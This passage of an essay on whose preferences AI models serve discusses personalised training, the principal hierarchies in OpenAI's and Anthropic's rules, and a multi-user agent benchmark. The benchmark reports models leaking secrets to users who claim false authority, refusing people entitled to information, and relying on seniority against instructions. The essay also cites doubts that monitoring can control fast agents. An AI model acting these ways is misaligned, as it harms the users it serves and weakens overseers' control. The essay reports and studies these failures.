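| Separate mixes for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning on everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-served group did better with random choice than with pooled training. Pooling raised the average for the population but lowered it for several groups. For the sky answers, random choice was much worse, partly because two of the six answers were false and few raters preferred them.

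Personalised training still leaves Steve depending on other people's ratings unless his group is very small. The method's main error term shrinks with the square root of the number of raters from the group, so a group making up 1% of the population needs a pool 100 times as large to get the same accuracy as the whole population. In a group of one, only Steve's own answers would count, and he would have to give many. Brodkey and colleagues also show that the worst case gets no better if the assistant's information about users is unrelated to what they like.

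Giving Ana and Steve separate answers about coffee works because her coffee doesn't affect his. This doesn't settle what the assistant should do if Ana asks for help reading Steve's messages. A model that served Ana's preferences perfectly would help her, and something else would have to protect Steve.

### Whose instructions come first

At present, much of that protection comes from rules that the companies write themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules take priority, followed by instructions from the developer whose product uses the model, then instructions from the user, and finally default guidelines, which developers and users can change. Instructions in text that the assistant merely reads, such as a web page, have no authority, so the assistant should treat them as information.

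Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict. A business can limit what Claude does for users, but it can't direct Claude to work against them. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Different users may have authority over different matters, as colleagues do in an organisation. People who aren't principals can't give Claude instructions, but Claude should still take their interests into account.

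Both documents handle conflicts mainly by ranking people's authority instead of adding up their wishes. This protects Steve from a majority of other users, since their wishes about him aren't instructions to his assistant. But it also gives him less authority than two parties whose interests may differ from his.

Both companies have asked the public about their rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's rules. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where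 they didn't.

In each case the company decided what to ask and which answers to adopt. If the public's wishes changed and the company's did not, the rules would change only as far as the company allowed. The public therefore advised the company, and neither exercise turned the assistant into a Group AI.

### Several users in one conversation

Companies increasingly put assistants into shared workplaces, where several people can give them instructions at once. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of this situation on 26 models in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. Chat software normally has a single place for "the user", so the researchers put everyone's labelled messages there.

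- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to new development while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. Each person has a numerical level of authority. The model has to decide which requests to accept and then carry them out.
- **Secrets.** A human resources director may see salary data, but an engineer may not. The engineer may claim false authority or put pressure on the model over several rounds.
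- **Meetings.** The model has to find a time that suits everyone, sometimes by asking people for information that they haven't yet given.

The tests supply the rule for settling conflicts, so they measure whether a model can follow a rule but not whether it can choose a fair one. Even the best model in the meeting test, GLM-5.3, succeeded only 80.1% of the time. Conflict also made models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when people's requests were compatible to 86.8% when they weren't. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for keeping secrets but only 60.4 for serving people who were entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 served those people better, scoring 84.1, but its score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds.

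For four older models, Yang and colleagues also ran matched tests with one user. In the instruction test, they kept only a person with top authority. In the secrets test, they removed the other people from the conversation. In the meeting test, a single organiser answered from everyone's calendars, so the constraints stayed the same. Each cell gives the score with several users, then the score with one:

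| Model | Conflicting instructions | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 → 66.5 | 78.3 → 89.6 | 97.4 → 100 | 66.4 → 89.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 → 77.7 | 100 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 99.5 | 63.0 → 94.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.7 → 55.5 | 98.2 → 94.0 | 55.1 → 63.4 | 50.0 → 76.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 71.2 | 96.9 → 88.5 | 89.6 → 98.8 | 68.9 → 90.3 |

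When tested with one user at a time, GPT-5.2 served authorised people almost perfectly but often gave secrets to an attacker. With several people present, it kept every secret but often refused people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked more secrets with several people present. Results from one user therefore don't predict even whether a model will leak more or less in a group, which supports the claim that conclusions about serving an individual can fail for a group.

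All four models scheduled meetings much better with a single organiser, although they had the same calendars to reconcile. This suggests that they had trouble keeping track of who had said what, an engineering problem that has little to do with aggregation rules.

Models can also apply their own ranking of people. Yang and colleagues gave junior staff the highest authority and told the models to ignore job titles. Three of the four models followed the instruction, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points, which suggests it partly relied on seniority. An explicit register of who had authority raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes governing a shared assistant through software that assigns each user a level of authority and keeps users' private records separate.

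These figures depend on the model that simulates the users. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker one, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points, so the differences within the study are more informative than the absolute scores.

### Correcting, refusing and replacing an assistant

A chat assistant lacks the power and independence of the AIs that Cederborg warns about. If it gives Steve bad advice, he can correct it, ignore it or switch to a competitor. He also has a good deal of self-referring influence in his own conversations, because the assistant usually drops a suggestion about his life when he tells it to. The worst result of a bad aggregation rule is therefore usually a bad piece of text, as with the Habermas Machine.

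But people can only correct mistakes they notice. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't complain that the assistant left it out. Switching assistants may not help either if competing companies train on similar raters.

Steve also can't correct an assistant that somebody else is using. If his landlord asks one to choose between tenants, Steve is neither its user nor its customer, and he may never learn what it wrote. He depends on the company's rules about third parties and on the law. LaCroix therefore argues that alignment needs both better training and institutions through which the people affected can contest how a system works. Steve faces this danger from any AI that serves an individual, whether or not a group rated its replies.

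Both problems grow when assistants act on their own. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a language model that drafts text on request to a copilot, and compares an agent, which carries out a whole plan, to an autopilot. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission or whether it may hand work to other agents.

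The assistant fills those gaps with the raters' pooled judgement and the company's rules. When it writes one reply, Steve can read all of it. If it takes a thousand steps overnight, he may see only a summary in the morning, and the assistant will have settled most of the details using other people's judgements. He is still its only user, but he decides a smaller share of what it does. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as monitoring and incentives, will work well on software that acts at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

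A model that serves millions of people applies the same scores in all their conversations, so an omission that makes one student miss a grant may make many others miss theirs. As long as the model only gives advice, some of them will find the missing information elsewhere. If agents fill in the applications, fewer will have a reason to look for it. Steve can still stop his own agent, but only the company can retrain the model that all the agents use.
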